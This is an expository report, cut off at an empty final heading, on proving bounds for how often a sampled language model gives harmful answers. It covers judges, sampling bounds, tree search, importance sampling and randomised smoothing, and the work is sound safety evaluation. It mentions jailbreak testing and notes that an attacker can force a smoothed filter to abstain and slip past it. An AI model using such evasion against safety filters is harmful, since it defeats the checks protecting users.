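# Provable bounds on the probability of harmful output from a sampled language model

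## What a bound on harmful output probability has to specify

Chat assistants run on large language models, which are programs that continue text. Given a user's prompt, the model produces a response one piece at a time. Most assistants choose each piece partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, then test them by sending harmful prompts and counting the bad responses. That count covers only the responses the testers happened to draw. A provable bound is a stronger result, a mathematical argument that, given stated premises, the chance of a harmful response is below (or above) some number. Whether useful bounds exist depends a good deal on what "the chance of a harmful response" means, because the phrase can refer to many different quantities.

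### From scores to a distribution over responses

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a score z(w) to every token w. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

q(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Lowering the temperature T shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and as T approaches zero, sampling gets closer to greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score. When T is above zero, the software draws one token at random according to q, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special end marker or reaches a length limit L.

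The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x follows from the product rule, as Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, set it out:

P(y | x) = q(y₁ | x) × q(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × q(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

For a fixed prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over whole responses. This distribution is too large to write out, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 128 tokens allow 10⁶⁴⁰ sequences (own arithmetic). But anyone can sample responses from it, and anyone who can read the model's next-token scores can compute the exact probability of a particular response.

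Suppose a user asks an invented model how to get into a neighbour's email account. The model has only two possible first words: "Sorry", with a score of 13.5, and "Sure", with a score of 0. "Sorry" always leads to a refusal. "Sure" leads to one of two continuations with equal scores, a working method or a joke about asking the neighbour nicely for the password. At temperature 1, softmax gives "Sure" a probability of about 1.37 in a million, and the product rule halves that to 0.69 in a million for the working method. These figures, and later ones for this example, are this report's own arithmetic.

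### The judge and the harm probability

Something has to decide which responses count as harmful. A judge J is a rule, a classifier or a person that labels a response to a prompt 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The harm probability of a prompt x is the chance that one sampled response Y gets the label 1:

p(x) = P[J(x, Y) = 1]

Equivalently, p(x) is the sum of P(y | x) over all responses y the judge labels harmful. If the judge in the example labels only the working method harmful, p(x) is 0.69 in a million, and the sentence "harmful output has probability at most one in a million" is true. It stays true only while six things are fixed: the judge, the prompts covered, the decoding settings, the number of draws, the source of randomness and the confidence level.

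### What the one-in-a-million claim leaves open

If the judge is replaced with one that counts every response without a refusal phrase as harmful, the joke counts as harmful, the harm probability doubles to 1.37 in a million, and the claim becomes false although the model has not changed. Real judges differ by more than that. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight common judges on identical outputs. On the same 520 responses from Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, one classifier counted 1.9% as harmful and another 7.7%. With a judge that scored harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as harmful, and 1.3% when only a 5 did. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

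The judge's definition must also specify what text it receives. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences for language models, reports a test in which the HarmBench classifier, a widely used judge, labelled the same saved outputs twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the attack's disguised version of it. Its verdicts differed by 71 to 87 percentage points.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates the judge from the "oracle criterion", the standard of harm that people care about. A proof can only bound the probability that the judge labels an output harmful, and the bound carries over to the oracle criterion only as far as the judge is accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited automated judges against 6,642 human labels and found that they performed close to chance on many adversarial outputs.

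A bound must also specify which prompts it covers. It might cover only the prompt in the example, every prompt within a few changed words of it (a neighbourhood), the average over a distribution of users' prompts, or every prompt that anyone could type. If one rewording in the neighbourhood narrows the gap between the two scores from 13.5 to 5, its harm probability is about 1 in 300. The claim then holds for the original prompt but fails for the neighbourhood by a factor of more than 3,000. If that rewording makes up one request in 100,000 and all other requests behave like the original, the average harm probability is 0.72 in a million, so the claim still holds for the distribution.

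Gaps of this size occur in practice. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) used another model to reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to craft attacks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated probability of harmful output was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 0.28 for the worst of its 25 rewordings. A bound proved only for the original wording would not have covered that rewording.

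The harm probability p(x) depends on the decoding settings, including the temperature T and the length limit L. In the example, it is 62 in a million at temperature 1.5 but zero under greedy decoding, because "Sure" never comes first. It is also zero with a length limit of one word, since no method fits into one word. Nazeri and colleagues require their judge to treat a response that has become harmful as harmful whatever follows, so a longer limit can raise the harm probability but never lower it. Chouldechova and colleagues include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) in the configuration that has to stay fixed, and a bound proved without those instructions may not hold once they are added.

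A bound must state how many draws it covers. The figure of 0.69 in a million is for one draw. If each draw has probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 50% for a million draws in the example. Angell and colleagues point out that a million queries a day, each with a harm probability of one in a million, yield one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63% (own arithmetic).

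For each of 313 harmful requests, they also sampled 10,000 responses from each of five small, openly available models with safety training. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of the requests, and gave at least one harmful answer among the 10,000 samples for 74.0% of them. These two figures differ in decoding settings as well as in the number of responses, but the share of requests with a harmful answer also rose steadily as more responses were sampled.

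A bound must also specify the source of randomness. In the example, the source is sampling noise, which comes from drawing tokens from the model. Nazeri and colleagues criticize earlier estimates for language models for concentrating on the random choice of a prompt from a dataset and leaving aside the model's own randomness. Some defences also add smoothing noise by randomly altering the prompt before the model sees it. If one altered copy in a thousand is the risky rewording from above, and the rest behave like the original, the probability of harm over both kinds of noise is about 4 in a million. For the unaltered prompt, it is still 0.69 in a million. Both figures are correct, so a reader can't tell which one a proof bounds unless the proof names the source of randomness.

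Outputs can also vary when decoding is meant to be deterministic. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to small models five times each with greedy decoding, changing only the random seed, which in theory should make no difference. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of the prompts, probably because of floating-point rounding on the graphics processors. The judge was also a sampled language model, and it gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 prompts whose five responses matched exactly. With such a judge, J in the definition of p(x) is random too, so a bound has to specify whether it averages over the judge's randomness.

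A bound needs a confidence level only when someone infers it from samples. Someone who has the toy model's scores can calculate p(x) directly. A tester who cannot see the scores might draw three million responses and find none harmful, which has about a one in eight chance of happening. The standard calculation then puts p(x) at no more than 1.0 in a million at 95% confidence, or 1.5 in a million at 99%, so the same data support a bound of one in a million at 95% confidence but not at 99%. The confidence level is a property of the procedure. Over many repetitions, a 95% procedure gives a false bound at most one time in twenty.

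### Estimates, upper bounds, certificates and lower bounds

Even when all six items are specified, a number given for the probability of harmful output can be any of four things, and safety papers do not always make clear which one they report.

A measured rate is the share of harmful responses in a sample. It estimates p(x) but does not bound it. A tester who draws 10,000 responses from the toy model will almost certainly measure a rate of zero, although the true probability is higher. More sophisticated estimates can be right on average and still fall far below the true value in a particular case. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, in which harmful responses are common, and weight each response by the ratio of its probability under the real model to its probability under the unsafe one. This estimate is right on average, and they report estimating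 probabilities around 10⁻⁴ with only 500 samples. For one request, though, the method returned exactly 0.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B, while a rewording of the same request scored 0.14. Untruncated softmax sampling gives every response some probability, so under it the true value cannot be zero if any possible response is harmful.

A statistical upper bound limits p(x) at a stated confidence level. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) draw n responses to a prompt, count the harmful ones and compute a number that is at least as large as p(x) with probability 1 − α or more, where α is the error rate the tester accepts. The method needs no knowledge of the model's internals. Scholten and colleagues list as a limitation that it needs a fixed prompt, so a bound for one wording does not apply to another.

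A bound that covers many prompts at once requires a certificate, a proven statement that a property holds for every input in a stated set. The best-developed certificates come from image classification. A classifier is certifiably robust if its label is guaranteed to stay the same for every input in some set around the original, such as all images within a given distance of it. This approach looks applicable here because a language model followed by a judge is also a kind of classifier. Together they form a random function from prompts to the labels harmful and harmless, and the central theorem of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) holds for "any deterministic or random function" on vectors of real numbers.

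A certificate can come with a confidence level. Cohen and colleagues cannot compute their classifier's probabilities exactly, so they estimate them from samples, and each guarantee holds with a chosen high probability. The guarantee is still a certificate because of the set of inputs it covers. For the email example, a certificate would have to establish that p stays below one in a million for the original request and every rewording in the neighbourhood, including those no tester has tried.

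Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on p(x). They treat the possible responses as a tree that branches at each token, search it for branches that the judge labels harmful, and add up their exact probabilities. Any harmful branches the search misses would only add to the total, so the sum cannot exceed p(x), and the bound needs no confidence level. In one test on Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, with a judge that looked for any of three listed chemical names, the search gave a lower bound of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary sampling with the same budget of about a thousand tokens found nothing harmful and gave an upper bound of 0.052 at 95% confidence. These bounds differ by a factor of more than 100,000, and one in a million lies between them, so the test neither proved nor refuted the one-in-a-million claim.

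A high enough lower bound can refute the claim, but no lower bound can establish it. On a request about robbing a bank, with the temperature at 0.4 and sampling restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each step, the search found a lower bound of 1.34 in a million. At temperature 1, it found a lower bound of only 0.018 in a million on the same request. This doesn't show that the higher temperature is safer, because the harmful responses may lie on branches the search didn't explore.

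## Bounds for one fixed prompt

In the easiest case, the prompt, the judge and the decoding settings are fixed, and only the harm probability is unknown. The tester may sample as many responses as the budget allows. Each response is like a flip of a biased coin, and the task is to bound the probability that it lands on "harmful". Clopper and Pearson solved this problem in 1934 with what is now called the Clopper-Pearson interval.

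### How many harmless responses a bound needs

Suppose the harm probability is p and the tester draws n independent responses. All n are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is small unless p is small. The tester picks an error rate α, say 5%, and rules out every p for which an all-harmless sample would have a chance below α. The largest p that survives solves (1 − p)ⁿ = α, so the upper bound is

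U = 1 − α^(1/n)

If the true p were above U, the tester would have less than a 5% chance of drawing this sample. For large n, U is close to ln(1/α)/n, which is about 3/n for a 95% bound because ln 20 ≈ 3. A hundred harmless responses give a bound of about 3%, and 10,000 give about 0.03%.

A bound of one in a million requires 2,995,731 harmless responses at 95% confidence and 4,605,168 at 99% (own arithmetic, as are the other sample sizes in this section). With a limit of 128 tokens per response, the 95% bound requires generating up to 383 million tokens for a single prompt, and the judge has to label every response. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls ordinary sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. That seems too pessimistic for the higher probabilities in this range. In their repeated-sampling test, Angell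 and colleagues drew 3.13 million responses from each model across the 313 requests. The same number of responses to one request could have supported a bound of one in a million at 95% confidence.

If three million sampled responses are all harmless, the probability of a harmful response is below about one in a million, with 95% confidence. A single harmful response among them raises the bound to about 1.6 in a million, and a tester who wants to allow for one and still reach one in a million needs about 4.7 million draws. The tester has to fix the number of draws before sampling. Sampling until the bound falls below the target gives the tester many chances to stop at a lucky moment, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

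A true claim can also take many draws to prove. The one-in-a-million claim is true of the email model, yet three million draws from it are all harmless only about one time in eight. To have a nine-in-ten chance of proving the claim, the tester needs roughly 75 million draws. If the true probability were 0.01 in a million, three million draws would all be harmless 97% of the time. The number of draws needed depends on how far the true probability is below the target, which the tester doesn't know in advance.

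Bounds for several prompts require more samples if they must all hold together than if each must hold only on its own. If a tester wants all 313 bounds to be correct together with 95% confidence, the simplest method divides the allowed 5% error probability equally among them. Each prompt then needs about 8.7 million harmless responses, for a total of about 2.7 billion.

Scholten and colleagues' upper bound, which they call the "binary leakage bound", is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound for any count of harmful responses. With a count of zero, it reduces to the formula above. They first tried it on a Llama 2 model that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Under greedy decoding the model seemed to have forgotten them, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the chance of a correct answer was above 10%. A high upper bound can result from too few samples, so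 it does not prove a leak by itself, but here the sampled answers did contain the supposedly forgotten facts. Similarly, when Scholten and colleagues drew 1,024 responses to each harmful request from three small models, average toxicity in the samples was higher than the greedy answer suggested. If all 1,024 responses to a request had been harmless, the upper bound on the chance of a harmful response would have been 0.29%.

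They also handle judges that give a score between 0 and 1 instead of a label. For any threshold x, they bound the chance of a score above x by the observed share of such scores plus a margin:

ε = √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

The margin comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far an observed distribution can differ from the true one. The inequality covers all thresholds at once, so the tester may choose the threshold x after looking at the data. But the margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and it remains even when no score exceeds the threshold.

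| Responses, none above the threshold | Threshold fixed in advance (Clopper-Pearson) | All thresholds at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.12 |
| 1,024 | 0.0029 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 0.00030 | 0.012 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0000010 | 0.00071 |

A bound of one in a million would take 1.5 trillion responses with the right-hand method. The bounds on the average score and its standard deviation use the same inequality, so they also need too many responses. For rare harm, it's much better to fix the threshold before sampling and count the responses that cross it.

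### Adding up harmful branches

Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on p by adding up the exact probabilities of harmful branches in the response tree. They require that once their judge labels the beginning of a response harmful, it keeps that label whatever text follows. The search can therefore stop at a harmful beginning and count the whole probability of that branch. Because it stops there, no response belongs to two counted branches, and the sum stays at or below p.

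This argument holds however the search chooses its branches, so Nazeri and colleagues can use a heuristic with no guarantee of its own. They compute the average difference in the model's internal activations between 64 harmful and 64 harmless example responses, then explore first the branches that are likely and whose activations point in the harmful direction. With a bad heuristic, the search finds less harm and the bound is lower, but it is still valid.

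A judge that looks for listed words automatically meets the requirement, because a word doesn't disappear when more text follows. A judge that assesses meaning may not meet it, and the lower bound can then be too high. In the email example, suppose a judge labels the opening "Sure" harmful but later labels the full joke harmless. The search would stop at "Sure" and give a lower bound of 1.37 in a million, when the true probability of harm is 0.69 in a million.

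The tree search also does not always beat sampling. In one test, Nazeri and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a request about bank robbery, with a judge that checked for words such as "gun" and "fire". At temperature 1, with the ten most likely tokens available at each step, about 9% of the sampled responses were harmful by this standard, and Clopper-Pearson gave a lower bound of 0.024. With the same token budget, the tree search gave a lower bound of 4.18 × 10⁻⁹. The harm was probably spread over a great many responses, each very unlikely, and the search added up only a few of them. The method is most useful when harm is too rare for sampling to find.

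### Why the tree gives no matching upper bound

After any search, the total probability of 1 is split into three parts: H for branches already known to be harmful, S for complete responses the judge labelled harmless, and R for everything unexplored. So p is at least H, which it equals if all of R is harmless, and at most H + R, which it equals if all of R is harmful.

This is easy in the email example. Once the search has followed "Sorry" to its refusal, the unexplored outputs have a total probability of 1.37 in a million, so p is at most that. Exploring one more harmless branch, the joke, lowers the upper bound to 0.69 in a million, which proves the claim without needing a confidence level.

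The judge must label every continuation of a harmful beginning as harmful, but a harmless beginning can still lead to a harmful response, so the search has to follow each harmless branch to the end marker or the length limit. To prove a bound of one in a million, the search must find completed harmless responses that together hold at least 99.9999% of the probability. This can take a very large number of responses, because real refusals are worded in so many ways. If each of 128 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of only 1.4 in a million, and the search would need hundreds of thousands of equally probable responses.

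This is why Nazeri and colleagues take their upper bounds from ordinary sampling. In the test on Llama 3.2 3B described earlier, those bounds ranged from 0.038 to 0.052, depending on the temperature. These values imply only about 70 to 95 harmless responses, apparently short refusals. Their interval is two-sided, so it allots half of the 5% error rate to the lower end. A one-sided bound from the same responses would be about 0.03 to 0.04. A bound of one in a million would take more than 30,000 times as many samples.

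The two methods could be combined. Suppose a search has found no harmful responses and has shown that complete harmless responses hold 99% of the probability. A tester could then sample only from the remaining 1%, by subtracting the explored probability at each branching point. About 30,000 harmless draws from that remainder would bound its harm probability at 1 in 10,000, and p at one in a million. Experiments would have to show whether a search can account for 99% of a real model's refusals to a given prompt. This is more plausible for a model that refuses in one short stock sentence.

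### Importance sampling and its weights

The estimate that Angell and colleagues obtain from an unsafe version of the model is a form of importance sampling. If q(y) is the probability of response y under the unsafe version and P(y) its probability under the real model, the estimate from k samples is

p̂ = (1/k) × Σ w(yᵢ) J(yᵢ), with w(y) = P(y)/q(y)

Each harmful sample adds its weight w to the average, and every other sample adds zero. The expected average equals the real model's probability of a harmful response because the unsafe version draws y with probability q(y), and q(y) × P(y)/q(y) = P(y). This requires the unsafe version to be able to produce every harmful response that the real model can produce.

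Suppose the unsafe version of the email model gives the working method a quarter of the time. Each such response has a weight of 2.74 in a million, so the probability being estimated is a quarter of that, or 0.69 in a million. An estimate from 500 samples is typically within 8% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 240 million samples for the same precision.

To build the unsafe version, Angell and colleagues weaken a direction in the model's activations that earlier research had linked to refusals. Weakening it further produces more harmful outputs but also moves the unsafe version further from the real model, which makes the importance weights vary more. They limit this by blending the two models' token probabilities and by switching to the real model after the first few tokens. In their tests, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer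 samples.

That comparison covers a limited range of probabilities. The benchmark was ordinary sampling with 10,000 responses per request, and Angell and colleagues left out requests for which it produced no harmful responses. At a harm probability of 10⁻⁷, a sample of 10,000 responses would nearly always contain no harmful ones, so the comparison doesn't check estimates that small, including the 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the first section.

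The benchmark is noisy even where it finds harm, as they acknowledge in a footnote. For a measured rate of 10⁻³, the footnote gives the 95% interval as 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which puts the upper end below the lower one. By my calculation, ten harmful responses in 10,000 give 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³, so the second exponent is a misprint. The upper end of the corrected interval is nearly four times the lower end.

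A bigger problem is that an estimate can be correct on average but far too low in almost every run. Suppose the email model has a third opening word, "Okay", which always leads to a working method and has a probability of 5 in a million. The true harm probability is now 5.69 in a million. If the unsafe version mostly boosts "Sure" and gives "Okay" a probability of only 1 in 100,000, an "Okay" response has a weight of 0.5. In 99.5% of runs with 500 samples, "Okay" never appears, and the estimate stays near 0.69 in a million. In the other 0.5% of runs, it jumps to about 1 in 1,000. These runs make the long-run average exactly right, but a tester who does one run will almost certainly conclude that the one-in-a-million claim holds, even though the true probability is more than five times higher. The tester can't detect the error from the samples, because their weights all look small and steady.

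Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They explain that language models are prone to it because the weight of a response is a product of one ratio per token, so small mismatches compound. If the real model gives each of 128 tokens 1.1 times the probability that the unsafe version does, the weight is about 200,000 (own arithmetic).

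A guarantee would need an upper bound on the weights. Mixing the two models equally at every token limits each token's ratio to 2, but over 128 tokens the bound on the weight is 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Switching to the real model early lowers this bound, because every later token contributes a ratio of exactly 1. A tester could also toss a coin to choose which model writes each whole response, which keeps every weight at 2 or below. Even then, excluding a harm probability of one in a million would take about six million draws, twice as many as plain sampling. This is because there might be harmful responses that the unsafe version practically never gives, and only the half of the samples that come from the real model could reveal them. Importance sampling saves so much work by relying on the unsafe version to be harmful in the same ways as the real model, which a proof can't assume.

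Yang and colleagues improve the estimates considerably by adjusting the model's weights (its internal parameters, unrelated to the importance weights above) to make the rare event more likely, and by strengthening a penalty when the importance weights start to look unstable. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. The most easily checked events were whether particular tokens appeared. For those with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The error was still substantial. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events this rare fell, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Because this error was measured on events whose probabilities were already known,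 it suggests a safety margin for similar events but proves nothing about harmful responses to a new prompt.

### What judge errors do to a bound

All these methods bound the probability that the judge labels a response harmful. Suppose the judge misses at most a share m of the responses that really are harmful. It then labels at least a share 1 − m of them correctly, so

P(labelled harmful) ≥ (1 − m) × P(really harmful)

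If the judge misses a fraction m of harmful responses, and U is an upper bound on the probability of labelled harm, then the probability of real harm is at most U/(1 − m). With m at 10%, a bound of 1.0 in a million becomes 1.1 in a million. With m at 50%, the bound doubles. With m at 90%, it increases tenfold, which is still small compared with the gaps between bounds in this section.

The bound's weak point is that m is hard to know. Its value has to hold for the harmful responses this model gives to this prompt, in the proportions the model gives them. A judge that catches 95% of the harmful responses in a benchmark might still miss the only kind that occurs here, such as working instructions inside a short story. Then m is 1, and the bound is vacuous. To measure m directly, the tester needs many harmful responses to the prompt, which are hard to collect if they are as rare as hoped. An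 unsafe version of the model can produce some, but in different proportions.

If the tester does have a suitable sample, the uncertainty from that sample also affects the result. Suppose people identify 200 harmful responses, drawn in the right proportions, and the judge has caught them all. By the same zero-count formula, m is at most 1.5% with 95% confidence. Combining this with a 95% bound on labelled harm gives a bound on real harm with at least 90% confidence, because each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

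An upper bound remains valid when the judge wrongly flags harmless responses, but it can become too loose to be useful. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand will flag about 3,000 out of three million, so the upper bound will be near 0.1% however safe the model is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found judges that perform close to chance on many adversarial outputs. Such a judge would flag too many harmless responses to give a small upper bound. Reviewers can read the 3,000 flagged responses and clear the harmless ones. The judge is then the classifier and the reviewers together, and any harmful response that the reviewers clear by mistake counts towards m.

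False alarms, meaning harmless texts counted as harmful, are the dangerous error for a lower bound because they can push the sum above the real probability of harm. The search by Nazeri and colleagues at least returns the texts it counted, so a person can read them and look for false alarms.

### What developers publish

Large developers describe their safety tests in system cards, which accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the company's current flagship, reports the share of responses that comply with its safety policies in deliberately difficult conversations, and states that the error rates do not represent average use. It also gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's training to refuse.

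Like the bounds above, these intervals have a confidence level, but they apply to an average over prompts. A refusal rate of 99% could mean that every prompt fails once in a hundred tries, or that one prompt in a hundred fails every time. A per-prompt bound would distinguish these cases. OpenAI also ran the jailbreak tests without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in production, so the results describe only one component of the system people use. In a note on its separate alignment tests, the company says that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. When a test finds no failures, Clopper-Pearson gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but only for the setting the tester sampled.

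Anthropic uses a similar format. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, a harmless response rate of 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29%, on requests that clearly violate its usage policy. The rate rose to 99.78% in the next version, and *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on that model's card, called the test saturated. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 summarises the results of such single-turn tests as "high harmless response rates".

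A rate of 99.78% leaves 0.22% of responses, which is 2,200 times one in a million (own arithmetic). The comparison is loose because a few bad prompts could account for all of that 0.22% while the other prompts are far safer than one in a million. None of these published rates is an upper bound on the probability of harm for a particular prompt. A developer could publish such a bound using the 1934 formula, but would need three million or more responses for each prompt.

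## How randomised smoothing certifies a classifier

A bound for one prompt covers only that wording, and users can write many others. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, changing one token of a 20-token prompt gives about two million variants, and changing two gives about 1.9 trillion (own arithmetic, as in this section's other worked examples). No tester can draw three million responses to each variant.

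Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by changing the system so that it adds random noise to each input. Two similar inputs then produce much the same mix of noisy inputs, so the classifier's average output can't differ much between them. The limit on this difference depends on the noise, which the defender chose, so the proof doesn't require any knowledge of the classifier's internals.

### The worst function with a given average

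Let f be any function that gives an input a score between 0 and 1. For text, think of a filter that scores a prompt 1 if it flags the prompt as harmful and 0 if it doesn't. Let p(z | x) be the probability that the noise turns the input x into the noisy input z. The smoothed function is the average score:

g(x) = E[f(z)] = Σ f(z) p(z | x)

Suppose g(x) = p_A for the original input x, and an attacker replaces x with x′. The defender knows p_A and both noise distributions but can't analyse f, which is usually a large neural network. The proof covers every function whose average over the noise at x is p_A, and finds the lowest average any of them can have at x′. The real f is one of these functions, so g(x′) is at least that lowest average.

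Here is a case with only three possible noisy inputs and p_A = 0.9:

| Noisy input | Probability starting from x | Probability starting from x′ | Ratio (x′ to x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The worst function scores highest where the score adds least to the average at x′ relative to what it adds at x, so we assign scores in order of that ratio, lowest first. Scoring A and B at 1 gives an average of 0.8 at x and 0.5 at x′. Scoring C at 0.5 supplies the remaining 0.1 at x and adds 0.25 at x′. So g(x′) is at least 0.75.

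No other function with the same average at x gives a lower g(x′). Any other such function gives a positive score to some noisy input while another input with a lower ratio is still below the maximum score. Shifting score from the first input to the second, in amounts that keep g(x) unchanged, reduces g(x′). Repeating this leads to the sorted function above, and the argument works for any number of noisy inputs.

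Neyman and Pearson used the same ordering in 1933 to find the best test of which of two distributions produced an observation. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) turned it into a general lemma for smoothing. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation as a fractional knapsack problem. Each noisy input z is an item with weight p(z | x) and value p(z | x′), and the task is to choose items, or fractions of items, that reach a total weight of p_A with the smallest possible total value.

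A certificate requires the lowest value over every x′ in the neighbourhood. For the noise types below, finding it takes no second search, because symmetry makes the bound depend only on the size of the change.

The bound is "tight given only p_A" because the sorted function is a possible f, so no method that uses only p_A can prove a better one. The real filter may do better than this worst case, and extra information about f can improve the bound. In the three-input example, if f can only output 0 or 1 and its average is at least 0.9, it must output 1 for all three inputs, so g(x′) is 1 instead of 0.75. Chen and colleagues also derive a certificate for such functions, but computing it can take exponential time, and their experiments use the fractional version.

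### Gaussian noise on images

Cohen and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value of an image and measure the attacker's change by the straight-line distance d between x and x′. The ratio of the two noise densities then depends only on how far z lies along the line through x and x′. The worst function scores 1 on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to that line and 0 on the other, so the problem reduces to one dimension.

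Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. To give an average of p_A, the boundary must lie Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from x. The changed input x′ is d/σ standard deviations closer to it, so

g(x′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

If p_A = 0.99 and the change is as large as the noise (d = σ), then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and the bound is Φ(2.33 − 1) = Φ(1.33), or about 0.908. The bound stays above one half as long as d is below 2.33σ, which is the certified radius for a majority vote between two labels.

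For a given p_A, more noise gives a larger radius, but it also makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' best classifier for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67% of unchanged images correctly and had a certified correct label at that radius for 49%. Their best classifier for a radius of 3.0 used four times as much noise, and the figures dropped to 44% and 12%. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel by its full range of 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

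### Average score, majority vote or single draw

The same f and the same noise can serve in three different systems, and the theorem guarantees something different for each. With p_A = 0.99 and d = σ, as above:

| What the system returns | Guarantee after the attacker's change |
|---|---|
| The average score over the noise | The average is at least 0.908 |
| The label with the most votes over the noise | The label stays the same |
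| The label of one randomly altered copy | The label is the original one with probability at least 0.908 |

A majority vote returns a fixed answer when 90.8% of the draws agree. If a system returns a single draw without a vote, as a chatbot does when it samples one reply, an attacker may raise its error rate from 1% to 9.2%.

An average-score system usually compares the average with a threshold, which need not be one half. A filter that flags a prompt when the average exceeds 0.1 tolerates larger changes than a majority vote does, but it may also flag more harmless prompts.

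The guarantee applies to the true majority vote over all possible noise, which nobody can compute for a large network. Cohen and colleagues' procedure takes votes on a sample of noisy copies and abstains if the result is too close. It returns a label other than the true majority with probability at most α, a limit the user sets. On unchanged ImageNet images, with α at 0.1%, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% of the time with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force frequent abstentions by choosing a change just inside the certified radius, where the vote is nearly even. If a safety filter lets prompts through when it abstains, an attacker can get past it this way.

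Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, study the single draw. Their bound uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. "The classifier makes an error" is an event about the noisy input, so its probability can't change by more than this distance. For Gaussian noise, the error rate rises by at most

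2Φ(d/2σ) − 1

At d = σ this is 0.383, so the bound on the error rate rises from 1% to 39.3%, much worse than the 9.2% above. But the formula doesn't use p_A, so it applies directly to an average over many images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, Pinot and colleagues report models with over 82% accuracy on unchanged images and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against changes of size 0.5.

They also show that the top label stays the same if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by at least twice the total variation distance. With two labels and d = σ, this requires p_A to be at least 0.883, while the theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires only a little more than 0.841.

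### Where p_A comes from

The formulas so far use the exact value of p_A, but the tester has to estimate it by running f on noisy copies of x. The estimate can be too high, which could make the certificate false, so the tester instead uses a lower confidence bound on p_A, such as the Clopper-Pearson bound.

Chen and colleagues prove that replacing the true p_A with a lower value is safe. If we scale down all the scores of the worst function for the true p_A until its average at x equals the lower value, its average at x′ cannot rise. The certificate for the lower value is therefore never stronger than the certificate for the true one.

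The tester samples only at x. If the lower bound on p_A is correct, the certificate holds for every x′ in the neighbourhood at once, so the tester doesn't need to divide the error rate among trillions of variants.

The number of noisy copies limits the radius that can be certified. If all n copies get the right label, the lower bound on p_A at confidence 1 − α is α^(1/n). Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, so the bound could not exceed 0.99993 and the radius could not exceed 3.81σ, even for a classifier that never makes a mistake. They guessed the most likely label beforehand from another 100 copies, because using the same sample to choose a label and bound its probability would favour labels that came up often by chance. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds.

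### Masking tokens

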